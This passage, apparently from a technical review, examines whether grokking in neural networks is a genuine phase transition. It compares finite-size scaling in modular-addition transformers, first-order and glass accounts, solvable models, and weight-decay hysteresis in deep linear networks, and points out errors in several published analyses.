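Another approach is to compare maps at several system sizes, because a true transition should sharpen in a characteristic way as the system grows. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* does this for modular addition, with the modulus p as the size and the fraction of the addition table used for training, f, as the control parameter. Every run used the same two-layer transformer of width 128, with a weight decay of 1.0 and at most 40,000 training steps.

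Their first sweep covered 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. The second sampled fractions from 0.36 to 0.46 more finely, with six primes from 149 to 397. They trained 50 seeds at every combination of prime and fraction, for a total of 6,500 runs in the first sweep and 3,300 in the second. All seeds at a given combination used the same training examples, so the results measure the effect of the starting weights but not of the choice of examples.

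For the order parameter, they gave each network held-out sums and recorded the vectors just before its final layer. They then found the directions in which these vectors varied most and computed

m = ln(variance in the top five directions / variance in all the others).

The value of m is 0 if the top five directions contain half of the variance and 4.6 if they contain 99%. A network that uses the rotation method should have a high m, because a few waves account for most of its activity. However, each frequency needs two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. A network with three frequencies could therefore spread its activity over six directions and one with five over ten, so m may also depend on how many frequencies a network uses.

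As the modulus increased, the rise of m with f became steeper and concentrated around the same fraction. A crossover can also get steeper over a limited range of sizes, so the researchers turned to the Binder cumulant, a standard tool for locating transitions in magnets:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²).

The angle brackets mean an average, here over the 50 seeds. U is 2/3 if every seed has the same m, and 0 if m is normally distributed around zero. In a magnet, m is the magnetisation, and U goes from about 2/3 in the ordered state to about 0 in the disordered one. U changes more abruptly in larger magnets, but at a continuous transition the distribution of m has nearly the same shape at every size, so the curves of U for all sizes cross near one point.

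For addition, the crossings clustered around f = 0.39 in the first sweep and 0.418 in the second, where their spread narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019. They did not drift significantly with size. In a crossover, we would have no reason to expect the curves to keep meeting at one fraction as the modulus grows, so the lack of drift is the paper's best evidence for a transition.

The crossing is weaker evidence of a transition here than it would be for a magnet, though. Memorising and generalising networks can both have positive values of m that vary little between seeds, which puts U near 2/3 on both sides of the boundary, with a dip between them. If the dips differ in depth and width, the curves can cross on the sides of the dips without a transition. The researchers also discarded outlying crossings and kept only the main group, which makes the spread look smaller.

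### Testing against a smooth change

The researchers next tested whether the fluctuations between seeds keep growing with size, as they should at a transition, or level off. For each modulus p, they took the largest variance of m over all training fractions, then compared two formulas for how it depends on p. A power law, proportional to p^k, grows without limit, while a·(1 − e^(−bp)) levels off at a.

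They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for a closer fit and higher for more parameters. Both formulas have two parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on the fit. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 in the first sweep and by 16.8 in the second. The second sweep has one variance for each of six primes, so a difference of 16.8 means that the squared errors of the levelling-off formula were about 16 times larger.

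This strongly rejects that formula, but not every smooth alternative. The formula starts at zero and bends downwards from the beginning, so the fastest growth it allows is a straight line. Any variance that grows faster than p over the measured range counts against it, including one that rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off at a modulus of 1,000. The second sweep covers less than a threefold range of moduli, which is too narrow to rule out such a curve.

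The researchers also used an unusual definition of susceptibility. Physicists multiply the variance by the size of the system, but the researchers multiplied it by the number of seeds, which was always 50. Their test therefore measures whether the variance itself grows with system size. In the cusp model, it doesn't grow in any of the three cases. It stays at about 3 for the first-order transition and shrinks for the continuous transition and the crossover.

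The variance of m can also grow because m has no upper limit. Suppose half of the seeds have m = 1 and half have m = 5, which gives a variance of 4. If the generalising networks reach m = 9 at a larger modulus, the variance rises to 16, even though the seeds are still split evenly. The curves for larger primes do lie higher. Dividing the variance by the squared difference between the memorising and generalising values of m would show how much of the growth comes from this effect.

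### One peak with a negative minimum

The evidence on whether the transition is first-order seems contradictory. A first-order transition should produce two peaks in the distribution of m, and it can also push the minimum of U below zero. In the first sweep, the minimum extrapolated to about 0 for very large moduli, which suggests a continuous transition. In the second, the minimum was negative for the two largest primes and extrapolated to −0.67 ± 0.11. But the researchers found only one peak at every combination they examined near the boundary, so they left the order of the transition open.

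The two findings can be compatible. Because m is positive on both sides of the boundary, U changes most when only a few seeds differ from the rest. The table shows this for 50 seeds, each with m = 1 or m = 5.

| Seeds with m = 5 | U |
|---|---|
| 0 or 50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −1.25 |
| 5 | −0.83 |
| 25 | 0.38 |
| 45 | 0.63 |

U reaches its minimum when two of the 50 seeds have switched. A distribution with 48 values close together and two far away has one main peak. The two outliers would make U strongly negative but fail one of the tests for a second peak, which requires similar numbers of seeds on each side of a gap. The researchers account for this by saying that a minimum that weakens after the extreme seeds are trimmed would not establish a first-order transition.

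A negative U shows that the seeds differ a lot, because when all values of m are positive, U can fall below zero only if the largest is more than three times the smallest. But it doesn't show why they differ. The outliers could have reached a second stable state, or they could just have generalised before the run ended, while the other networks needed more training.

### Could the boundary in the data be a time limit?

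To avoid measuring unfinished runs, the researchers averaged m over the last 1,000 steps and stopped a run early only if the network had grokked and m had become steady. But m can also be steady for 1,000 steps in a network that has not grokked, and they ended its run after 40,000 steps regardless.

Their phase diagram gives a reason to suspect that some runs were too short. They varied the training fraction and weight decay at a modulus of 113, and the boundary of the grokking region moved with weight decay. According to the theory of Varma and colleagues, the amount of data needed should not depend on weight decay once training has finished. Either the theory fails for this transformer, or some runs ended too early.

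In earlier experiments, transformers also generalised on addition from less than 39% to 42% of the table. At a modulus of 113, 30% was enough in Nanda and colleagues' runs, and 12% was enough in the longest run by Varma and colleagues. The architecture and settings differed, so these results don't prove that the boundary would move in longer runs, but they make training length important to vary. The limit of 40,000 steps could also affect the moduli unequally, because the table for 397 has 56 times as many entries as the one for 53, so training passes through it far fewer times.

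Repeating the second sweep with runs of 160,000 and 640,000 steps would test this. If the crossings move to smaller fractions each time, their position depends on how long the networks train. If they stay near 0.42, the boundary is more likely to be a real threshold. The researchers could then test for hysteresis by starting half of the networks from solutions that already generalise.

A deeper problem is using the modulus as the measure of size. Increasing it makes the task larger but leaves the network unchanged, so a width of 128 may eventually be too small to distinguish all the possible answers. The researchers concede that the main obstacle could then shift from the task to the network's capacity. They chose the modulus because widening the network would change the model. But the theory that predicts a first-order transition in two-layer networks describes very wide networks, so testing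 it would require varying the width.

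## Two-layer networks: grokking as a first-order transition, and the glass alternative

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) developed the theory behind the first-order claim in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They calculate the distribution of a network's weights after training has settled, and how it changes with the amount of data, the noise and the width of the network. Past a critical point, some neurons abruptly start representing the rule. Some physicists instead compare grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass, and others have solved models in which the test error reaches zero without a jump.

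### Noisy training until the weights settle

In the main example, a student network with one hidden layer learns from a teacher. The student has N neurons and computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ erf(wᵢ·x),

where x is a list of d random numbers, wᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, and aᵢ is its output weight. The teacher depends on the input only through its component z = w*·x along one fixed direction w*. The correct answer is

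y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with ε = −0.3.

The linear part, z, is easy to learn and the cubic part is hard. They are uncorrelated, so the student can learn one without the other.

Rubin and colleagues train the student by gradient descent with weight decay, and add a little random noise to every weight at each step. The noise keeps the weights moving, but their probability distribution eventually settles into an equilibrium that doesn't depend on the starting weights.

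In a wide network, each neuron responds to the errors left in the average output but hardly affects them by itself. Rubin and colleagues can therefore treat the neurons as independent draws from one distribution. Their order parameter is the overlap Φ = w·w*, which is near zero for a neuron that ignores the teacher's direction. Its probability is proportional to e^(−d·s(Φ)), where

s(Φ) = Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π)·g·(b − 2cg)² and g = Φ²/(1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ²).

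The first term penalizes larger weights, and σ_w² sets how widely they would spread without any data. The second term favors weights that correct errors, and b and c measure how much of the linear and cubic parts is still missing from the output. The function s corresponds to the potential in the cusp model, and the input dimension d corresponds to the system size.

The number u, which Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction, combines the control parameters:

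u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN).

Here n is the number of training examples, σ² is the noise variance and σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. Doubling the data or halving the noise variance quadruples u, and halving the width doubles it.

Let σ_w² = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = −0.3, so the student has learned 70% of the linear part and none of the cubic part. For small u, the only minimum of s is at Φ = 0. At u = 28.3, two more minima form, one on each side of zero. At u = 29.5, these minima are at Φ = ±0.71 and are as deep as the one at zero, which disappears only at u = 34.9. In the full theory, b also changes with u, and the minima become equally deep at about u = 30.2.

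A neuron between these limits has to cross a hump to change state, but the hump can be low. At u = 29.5 its height is 0.0094d, where d is the input dimension. For d = 150 the height is 1.4, which multiplies the typical wait by about 4. For d = 1,000 it is 9.4, which multiplies the wait by about 12,000.

### The mixed phase

Only some of the neurons switch at the critical value. Each neuron that aligns with the teacher reduces the missing cubic part, which makes aligning less favourable for the others, so only enough neurons switch to keep the minima equally deep. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour in a closed container, where each droplet that forms relieves the pressure, so liquid and vapour coexist until all the vapour has condensed. In a network, the mixed phase lasts until u is large enough for every neuron to align.

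The jump is therefore in the overlap of a single neuron, while the output of the whole network changes steadily through the mixed phase, with a kink at each end.

Rubin and colleagues also apply the theory to addition modulo a prime P, using a network that squares the input to each hidden neuron. If a neuron represents both numbers by waves of the same frequency and of size r, the cost of those waves is

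P(r² − ua²r⁴ + γr⁶/3),

where a is the share of the correct answer still missing from the output, and u has a slightly different formula. For small r the r² term dominates, so a weak wave costs more than it gains and a barrier separates r = 0 from a useful wave. The same condition appeared in Varma and colleagues' framework, where both kinds of network can be stable if scores grow faster than the square of the weights. In this network, they grow as the cube. Rubin and colleagues added the r⁶ term as an extra penalty to keep the weights finite, and chose its form to simplify the mathematics. An approximate calculation with a more natural penalty gave similar results.

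For P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, the missing share of the answer falls from 100% to 70%. These values come from solving the equations numerically, not from trained networks.

### What the experiments tested

Rubin and colleagues tested the theory by training 200 student networks at each of several sizes. The standard setup had 700 neurons, 3,000 examples and an input dimension of 150. They scaled the width and the data down to one eighth and up to double, adjusting the other settings to keep u fixed. Each network trained for 360,000 epochs at one of five noise variances between 0.1 and 0.3.

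The students began to learn the cubic part when the noise variance fell below about 0.18, and the change was sharper in larger networks. At the standard size, a noise variance of 0.18 gives u = 30.2, as predicted. However, the experiment included no variance between 0.15 and 0.20, so it locates the threshold only within that interval. The measured distribution of overlaps is more specific evidence, because below the threshold it showed a distinct group of aligned neurons, and its shape came closer to the theory as the networks grew.

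The theory leaves out the delay that defines grokking. It describes equilibrium, so training time doesn't appear in it. It also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. For modular addition, the training set is the whole table.

An experiment in the appendix partly fills this gap. Rubin and colleagues trained 50 networks on only 600 examples for 7 million epochs, at widths of 2,800, 1,400 and 700. In the narrower networks, the distribution of overlaps developed two extra peaks away from zero. At a width of 700, the test loss also fell sharply after a long period without improvement. Delayed generalisation and two groups of neurons can therefore occur in the same networks, but the experiment doesn't show that waiting at a barrier caused the delay. Rubin and colleagues present that link as a conjecture.

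Rubin and colleagues did not test for hysteresis. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, credit them with demonstrating it, but they do not mention it in their main text or appendices. In every experiment, they trained separate networks at each noise level or width, for long enough to reach equilibrium, where any dependence on the starting point should have disappeared. Their theory does suggest that hysteresis should appear over shorter times when the input dimension d is large, because the hump grows with d.

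### The glass account

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reject the first-order account for transformers. A liquid cooled too quickly to crystallise can become a glass, whose disordered molecules then rearrange very slowly towards a more stable state. In their analogy, the training loss is the energy, and the optimiser lowers it so quickly that the network gets stuck in a memorising state. The small gradients at low loss then make further progress slow.

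To look for a barrier, Zhang and colleagues measured entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight space occupied by networks with a given training loss and test accuracy. They divided combinations of loss and accuracy into bins and kept a running entropy estimate for each. The weights moved like particles under random kicks, and at every update the program raised the estimate for the current bin and pushed the weights towards bins with lower estimates. Once the weights visit all bins equally often, the differences between the estimates match the real differences in entropy. For example, a bin with 22,000 times the volume of another ends up with an estimate higher by 10.

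They applied this to a one-layer transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues, with a modulus of 67 and half the table for training. They also limited the range of the weights, because the volumes would otherwise be infinite. Mapping ordinary addition took 60 million updates, or about 6,000 GPU hours.

At low training loss, entropy did not dip between memorising and generalising networks. The test accuracy with the highest entropy also changed continuously with training loss. Ordinary training with AdamW took a very different path. It first reduced the training loss while test accuracy was low, and only later moved to the high-entropy states, which generalise. The results were similar for x² + y, which networks also grok. For x³ + xy² + y, which the networks never learned, even the highest-entropy states failed to generalise.

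Two further experiments support the view that the delay comes from the path training takes. When Zhang and colleagues held the weight norm at 30, grokking largely disappeared and AdamW stayed close to the high-entropy path. They also built an optimiser from their sampling method that used only the training loss. It generalised after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while the weight norm rose to about 175, so generalising doesn't require small weights. However, the optimiser was sensitive to its settings and became unstable near generalisation.

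### Why the missing barrier does not settle the question

Zhang and colleagues say their results overturn the first-order account, but they measured a different quantity. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, the barrier lies along the overlap of a single neuron. The whole network's test accuracy can rise steadily as more neurons cross this barrier, so a map of training loss and test accuracy could miss it. Such a map also combines all networks with the same loss and accuracy, whether or not a low-loss path connects them.

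The continuous curve is also weaker evidence than it seems, because training loss plays the role of energy. When ice melts, which is a first-order transition, the proportion of water grows steadily with the heat absorbed but jumps as a function of temperature. An equivalent test for networks would vary the noise or weight decay. Zhang and colleagues also mapped the entropy at only one training fraction, so their maps can't show what happens near a critical amount of data. They suggest that differences in architecture and data may explain the disagreement, and they limit their conclusions to one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic.

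In the glass account, weights that move at random drift toward generalising solutions because those solutions occupy a large volume. But the full-batch runs of Nanda and colleagues had no batch noise, so weight decay is a more likely cause of the drift in those runs. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) raises the related objection that the entropy map shows which solutions are accessible but doesn't describe the dynamics directly. Slow relaxation describes the runs well, but the glass analogy doesn't yet predict how long the delay lasts.

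### Solvable models with a continuous transition

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solve models that have neither a barrier nor glassy dynamics. In the simplest one, each input is a number on a line. Positive examples lie above ε and negative ones below −ε, and they become exponentially rarer further out. The model learns a threshold B and classifies anything above it as positive. With L2 weight decay λ, the threshold follows

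B(t) = B∞ + (B(0) − B∞)e^(−(1 + λ)t), where B∞ = m/(1 + λ),

and m is the average of the training inputs. When B is above ε, the test error is ½(1 − e^(ε − B)), the share of inputs that fall between ε and B. When B is between −ε and ε, the error is zero.

Suppose ε = 0.1, m = 0, λ = 0 and B(0) = 1, and the smallest positive training example is 0.3. The training error reaches zero at t = 1.2, when B falls to 0.3, but the test error is still 9%. The test error drops to 1.7% at t = 2 and reaches zero at t = 2.3, when B falls to 0.1. Just before it reaches zero, the test error is proportional to the time remaining. Žunkovič and Ilievski describe this as a second-order (continuous) transition with a critical exponent of 1. In a model with inputs spread evenly over two D-dimensional balls, the exponent is (D + 1)/2, so the error approaches zero more gradually in higher dimensions.

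This differs from a continuous transition as defined elsewhere in this report, because training time isn't a control parameter. But the model also has a threshold in weight decay, λ. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.15, B settles at 0.15 without weight decay, which gives a test error of 2.4%. The final error falls to 1.0% at λ = 0.25 and reaches zero at λ = 0.5. The final error at each λ is the same whether λ is rising or falling, because the loss has only one minimum.

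Even so, the simplest model is a poor match for modular addition. With ten random examples per class, its test error averages only about 5% when its training error reaches zero. It lacks the long interval of poor test accuracy that Zhao's definition of grokking requires.

Žunkovič and Ilievski connect these models to a harder task, the cellular automaton rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells. Each new cell depends only on the old cell and its two neighbours. A suitable fixed attention layer turns the task into separating two groups of points with a linear classifier, as in the solvable models. When this layer picked out the neighbours exactly, the error fell in a single jump of one quarter, which they call first-order. But the neighbours have only four possible combinations, so a smooth change in the classifier can correct a quarter of the cases at once, without two competing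 stable states.

### Observations that could separate the accounts

The three accounts may apply to different cases, and *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* suggests that "grokking" covers several mechanisms. But the accounts lead to different expectations for the same network. The table extrapolates each account to tests that its proponents did not run.

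| Test | First-order theory | Glass account | Local-rule models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the noise, then raise it again | a loop that lasts much longer at larger input dimensions | a lag that shrinks with slower changes | no loop once the weights settle |
| Reduce the training loss more slowly | the same equilibrium | less memorisation and a shorter delay | the same final classifier |
| Follow single neurons during the delay | sudden switches at different times | gradual, uneven change | smooth change in the classifier |

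The noise sweep would be easiest in the student networks of Rubin and colleagues, because the theory already predicts the threshold. An experimenter could start with settled networks at a noise variance of 0.3, lower it in small steps to 0.1 and then raise it again, repeating this at several input dimensions. The original input dimension of 150 may be too small, because the hump is low there.

The most direct test of the glass account would vary the speed of "cooling", or how quickly the training loss falls, while keeping the final settings the same. Fixing the weight norm doesn't isolate that speed, because it also removes the strongly memorising states from the available space. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* adds a way to study the delay itself, by branching several copies from one state and measuring how similar their paths remain.

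Single neurons may give the clearest evidence for or against a mixed phase. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* looked for two groups among networks trained from different seeds and found only one. That doesn't count against the theory of Rubin and colleagues, in which the two groups are neurons within the same network. If every network had a similar share of aligned neurons, the network averages would form a single peak. An experimenter could instead record how strongly each neuron in a modular-addition network responds to the key frequencies throughout the delay. If neurons switch one by one and few stay at intermediate strengths, barriers are likely, even if the average rises smoothly.

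## Deep linear networks: hysteresis produced by weight decay

It is hard to establish whether a barrier slows down grokking in a transformer, but a short calculation shows where the barriers are in a deep linear network. Such a network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear step between them, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Training it is still a nonlinear problem, because the weights of different layers multiply each other. As a result, weight decay creates two stable states with the same training settings when the network has three or more layers.

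### Two stable states from three weights

The smallest example has one weight in each of three layers. For an input x with variance 1, the network returns w₁w₂w₃x, and the correct answer is hx. With weight decay B, the total loss is

½(w₁w₂w₃ − h)² + (B/2)(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²).

Let s be the product of the weights, which is the strength the network has learned. Many combinations of weights give the same s, but three equal weights have the lowest penalty. For s = 0.216, the squares of three weights of 0.6 add up to 1.08, while those of 1, 0.6 and 0.36 add up to 1.49. Training with weight decay also leads to equal weights, because the difference between any two squared weights shrinks in proportion to e^(−2Bt). Each weight then equals s^(1/3), and the loss depends only on s:

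F(s) = ½(s − h)² + (3/2)B s^(2/3).

Away from zero, the slope of F vanishes where B = s^(1/3)(h − s). The right side rises from zero at s = 0 to a maximum at s = h/4 and falls back to zero at s = h. For B below the maximum, the equation therefore has two solutions. The larger one is a minimum, the learned state, and the smaller one is the top of the hump between that minimum and s = 0. They merge, and the learned state vanishes, at

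B = 3(h/4)^(4/3).

The learned state has the same loss as the zero state when s = h/2, which happens at

B = (h/2)^(4/3).

For h = 0.8, these values are 0.351 and 0.295. The loss of the zero state is 0.320 for every B.

| Weight decay B | Learned strength s | Loss of learned state | Barrier from zero to learned | Barrier from learned to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.123 | 0.0008 | 0.198 |
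| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.233 | 0.0064 | 0.094 |
| 0.295 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.340 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.351 | 0.20 | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0 |

The zero state stays locally stable at every positive B. If all three weights are 0.01, their product is 0.000001, so the fit improves by 0.0000008, while a weight decay of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.000015. Weaker weight decay makes the hump lower and moves it closer to zero but never removes it.

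If an experimenter slowly raises B from 0.1 in a network without noise, s shrinks from 0.69 to 0.20, then drops to zero at B = 0.351. When the experimenter lowers B again, s stays at zero throughout. In the cusp model, a long enough reverse sweep restores the original state, but this network recovers only with noise or new starting weights.

### Why two layers are not enough

With two layers, the penalty for a given strength s is smallest when both weights are √s, so the loss is ½(s − h)² + Bs. Its only minimum is at s = h − B when B is below h and at s = 0 otherwise. The learned strength therefore falls to zero without a jump as B rises, and retraces the same path as B falls. The zero state is unstable whenever h exceeds B, because the product of the weights and the penalty are both quadratic in the weights near zero. With one layer, s = h/(1 + B), which never reaches zero, so there is no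 transition.

Ziyin and Ueda's *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) found no transition in linear regression, a continuous transition in networks with one hidden layer, and a first-order transition in networks with two or more.

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, derived the thresholds for any depth and for data with many features. A feature here is a direction in the inputs that the data link to a direction in the outputs, and h is the strength of the link. If the correlations among the inputs line up with these directions, each feature has its own independent loss F(s). As weight decay rises, the network then loses its features one at a time, starting with the weakest. In a three-layer network, a feature with h = 0.9 survives up to B = 0.411. The formulas of Ladewig and colleagues give these values for h = 0.8:

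| Layers | Both states have equal loss at B = | Learned state vanishes at B = |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no second state | 0.8, without a jump |
| 3 | 0.295 | 0.351 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.275 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.194 |

In deeper networks, the learned state is metastable over a wider range. Ladewig and colleagues point out that without noise, these are phase transitions in the strict sense at any network size. They leave open whether the transitions survive in large networks with noise.

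### Simulations with two outcomes at one setting

In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) looked for this hysteresis in a nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 15 sigmoid neurons. The network had to predict one number from two others, all strongly correlated. In one series, they raised weight decay in small steps and started each run from the weights of the previous one. In the other, they trained a new network from random weights at every step.

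The networks that kept their weights stayed accurate up to a higher weight decay than the new networks did. Near the threshold, some new networks learned the task, while others with the same settings ended with all their weights near zero. These results are good evidence of two stable or long-lived states. They do not show a complete hysteresis loop, because Ersoy and Wiesner did not lower weight decay again, and the new networks started from random weights rather than from the zero state.

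Wang and Jacot (2023) give more direct evidence in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*. They trained three-layer linear networks to complete a 2 × 2 table with 1 and 1 on the diagonal, 0.25 below it and the last entry missing. Filling in 4 gives a table of rank 1, in which each row is a multiple of the other, and any other number gives rank 2. They trained one network with a high learning rate and strong weight decay, and from time to time continued training a copy with much lower values of both. Copies made before about step 2,000 ended with rank 2 and the wrong value for the missing entry, while later copies ended with rank 1 and the right value. All the copies had the same final settings, so the solution each one reached depended on its training history.

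### The trapping experiments

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately used the zero state to trap a three-layer linear network. They trained the network on 512 examples containing two features, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, and raised weight decay until it lost one or both features. They then lowered weight decay and continued training. They repeated each experiment with 50 seeds, using a learning rate of 0.08 and a batch size of 64.

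| Starting point | Weight decay used to prepare it | Epochs until the network had both features |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | none | about 10 |
| Weaker feature missing | 0.361 | about 5,500 |
| Both features missing | 0.43 | more than 10,000 |

When both features were missing, the network recovered them one after the other, with a long plateau before each.

If batch noise ends these delays, as Ersoy and Wiesner argue, the average wait τ should depend on the height of the hump in the same way as in the cusp model with noise. Chemists call this the Arrhenius law:

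τ = τ₀e^(ΔE/T).

Here ΔE is the height of the barrier, T is the strength of the noise, and τ₀ sets the time scale. In chemistry T is proportional to the temperature, but in training it is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The gradient error for a batch of m examples has variance proportional to 1/m, so a step with learning rate η adds noise with variance proportional to η²/m. Covering a given distance takes about 1/η steps, so the accumulated variance is proportional to η/m.

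The wait is very sensitive to the ratio ΔE/T. If the ratio is 5, the exponential factor is about 150. Doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate doubles the ratio, which raises the factor to about 22,000.

The law predicts that the logarithm of the waiting time increases linearly with m/η. Ersoy and Wiesner measured escapes at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, with the batch size fixed at 64. They fitted a straight line to the results (R² = 0.991) and estimated a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05 from its slope.

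This fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because any training process takes longer at a lower learning rate, even if it has no barrier to cross. If the waiting time were simply proportional to 1/η, a straight line through the same five points would still have an R² of 0.91. A better test would vary the batch size at a fixed learning rate and count steps instead of epochs, because this changes the noise without changing the length of each step.

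### Errors in the published numbers

The paper gives two values for the weight decay in the trapping experiments, 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in the figure caption. At 0.32, the weaker feature has a lower loss in its zero state (0.320) than in its learned state (0.340), so the networks that escaped the zero state, the supposed trap, would have moved to a higher loss.

Ersoy and Wiesner call the state with both features the global minimum at a weight decay of 0.32 because the learned state vanishes only at a higher value. That makes the learned state locally stable, but it is the global minimum only below the equal-loss point of 0.295. In their sweep, the weaker feature vanished at 0.36, slightly above the theoretical 0.351. In a three-layer network, the equal-loss point is 84% of the vanishing point for any h, so using the measured value raises it only to about 0.302, still below 0.32.

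At 0.03, the learned state does have a much lower loss, and the escapes go in the expected direction. But the barrier would be only about 0.00002, thousands of times lower than the estimate from the Arrhenius fit.

The paper's calculation of the barrier at 0.32 is also wrong. It puts the top of the hump at s = 0.41 and its height at 0.003, but 0.41 does not solve the paper's equation for the resting points. For h = 0.8, the solutions are 0.093 (the top of the hump) and 0.343 (the learned state), which makes the barrier 0.028 high. A strength of 0.41 solves the equation at a weight decay of about 0.29, where it is the learned state. The paper's first loss formula also omits a factor equal to the number of layers, which later formulas include.

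The fitted barrier of 0.15 was about 50 times higher than the calculated one. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap to the network's 170 weights, which make routes over the barrier harder to find. But the correction for this in their formula is proportional to T, so dividing it by T leaves a constant, which shifts the line in the Arrhenius plot without changing its slope. The correction therefore can't explain the gap, although it raises the calculated barrier to 0.028, about a fifth of the fitted one.

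The direction of their sweep is also unclear, since one appendix describes rising weight decay and another falling weight decay. The jumps at 0.36 and 0.42 fit a rising sweep, because they lie close to the points where the learned states vanish. In a falling sweep, the zero states would remain stable past those points.

The errors don't affect the main theoretical result, since two stable states and hysteresis follow directly from F(s). The experiments still show that the starting point can lengthen training several hundredfold at the same settings. But they don't establish the height of the barrier or, if weight decay was 0.32, that the networks escaped from a metastable state to a better one.

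### Can batch noise open the trap?

In the trapping experiments, escape means recovering a missing feature, which raises the rank, but Wang and Jacot argue that batch noise moves networks only from higher to lower rank. They prove that once a linear network with at least three layers is close enough to a solution of rank r or lower, it never leaves for a higher rank, provided that weight decay and the learning rate are small enough. From anywhere outside this region, the network has some chance of entering it and eventually does.

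The three-weight example shows why the noise is so one-sided. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two. Suppose all three weights are 0.01 and an unusual batch makes the target look like 2 instead of 0.8. The batch then pushes each weight up with a strength of 0.0002, while a weight decay of 0.32 pulls it down with a strength of 0.0032. This noise fades as the weights approach zero, so it can't push them away from zero again. Noise added directly to the weights, as in the experiments of Rubin and colleagues, doesn't fade this way.

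The Arrhenius law assumes noise that does not fade. Wang and Jacot consider that approximation inadequate for batch noise because it allows jumps in both directions and favours solutions with lower loss, whereas in their theorem rank matters rather than loss.

The theorem may not rule out the escapes that Ersoy and Wiesner observed. A learning rate of 0.08 may be too large for it to apply, and Wang and Jacot proved it for completing a table, though they expect this part to hold more generally. Slow drift is also unlikely to explain the delay of 5,500 epochs. Over those 44,000 steps, even a weight decay of 0.03 would shrink small weights by more than 40 orders of magnitude if nothing counteracted it. Some form of noise or instability must therefore have kept the missing feature from disappearing completely.

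Measurements during the delay could help identify the cause of the escapes. If rare random pushes cause them, the waiting times across seeds should be roughly exponentially distributed, with a standard deviation close to their mean. The strength of the missing feature should also rise and fall back several times before it finally grows. An experimenter could then add noise directly to the weights and check whether the waiting times follow the Arrhenius law more closely.

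### From trapping to grokking

Even if batch noise can free a trapped network, it isn't clear that grokking networks are trapped. Ersoy and Wiesner had to create the trap by first training with stronger weight decay. When the network started from random weights, it learned both features in about 10 epochs. Ordinary grokking runs also start from random weights, so to explain them, the theory would have to show that normal training leads into such a trap.

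A linear network also can't memorise arbitrary examples. In the main trapping experiments, training and test error stayed close, so the gap that defines grokking did not appear. To produce a gap, Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network on only 25 examples, with the weaker feature missing and a weight decay of 0.0025. Test error stayed above training error for about 1,500 epochs, and then both fell abruptly. They conclude that memorisation isn't necessary for grokking. But training error also fell late, so this run does not count as grokking by Zhao's definition.

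The run with 25 examples is also poor evidence for escape by noise. Its batch size was 64, so each batch would normally have contained the whole training set, leaving no batch noise. At this weight decay, the barrier is only about 10⁻⁸ high, and weights slightly above zero are past it. In the three-weight model, starting weights of 0.01 would grow without any noise, with a delay of about 1,500 steps at the run's learning rate of 0.1. The plateau may therefore have been a saddle plateau.

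The jumps that Wang and Jacot describe are closer to grokking in that their network first fits the known entries with an unnecessarily complex solution, then moves to a simpler one that also predicts the missing entry. In the modular-addition transformer, the weights likewise concentrate on a few frequencies as test accuracy rises. However, Wang and Jacot warn that the wait for a jump can be "absurdly large" unless the learning rate is high. With a smaller known off-diagonal entry of 0.1, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks did.

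### Evidence from nonlinear networks

The jumps also occur in nonlinear networks. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 sigmoid neurons to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They raised weight decay from zero in small steps, continuing each time from the previous weights.

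The error and the size of the weights both jumped at the same five main points, and at each one the network lost the ability to recognise one or more digits. Networks that started from three different solutions followed almost identical curves, and a learning rate ten times higher left the jumps in the same places, so the jumps are unlikely to be accidents of a particular run.

Ersoy and colleagues raised weight decay but never lowered it again, so their experiment showed jumps but did not test for hysteresis. A sweep back down would also need a different stopping rule, because they ended each run after five epochs without improvement, and trapped linear networks could go thousands of epochs before recovering.

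The linear theory describes such networks only when weight decay is strong. Ladewig and colleagues found that tanh networks trained on normally distributed data jumped near the predicted points, but a linear function is the best solution for those data. In the MNIST networks with strong weight decay, the number of patterns in each layer's weights also changed at the jumps. Below a weight decay of about 0.02, the layers behaved differently from one another and the patterns no longer appeared suddenly, so Ladewig and colleagues conclude that the linear theory fails there.

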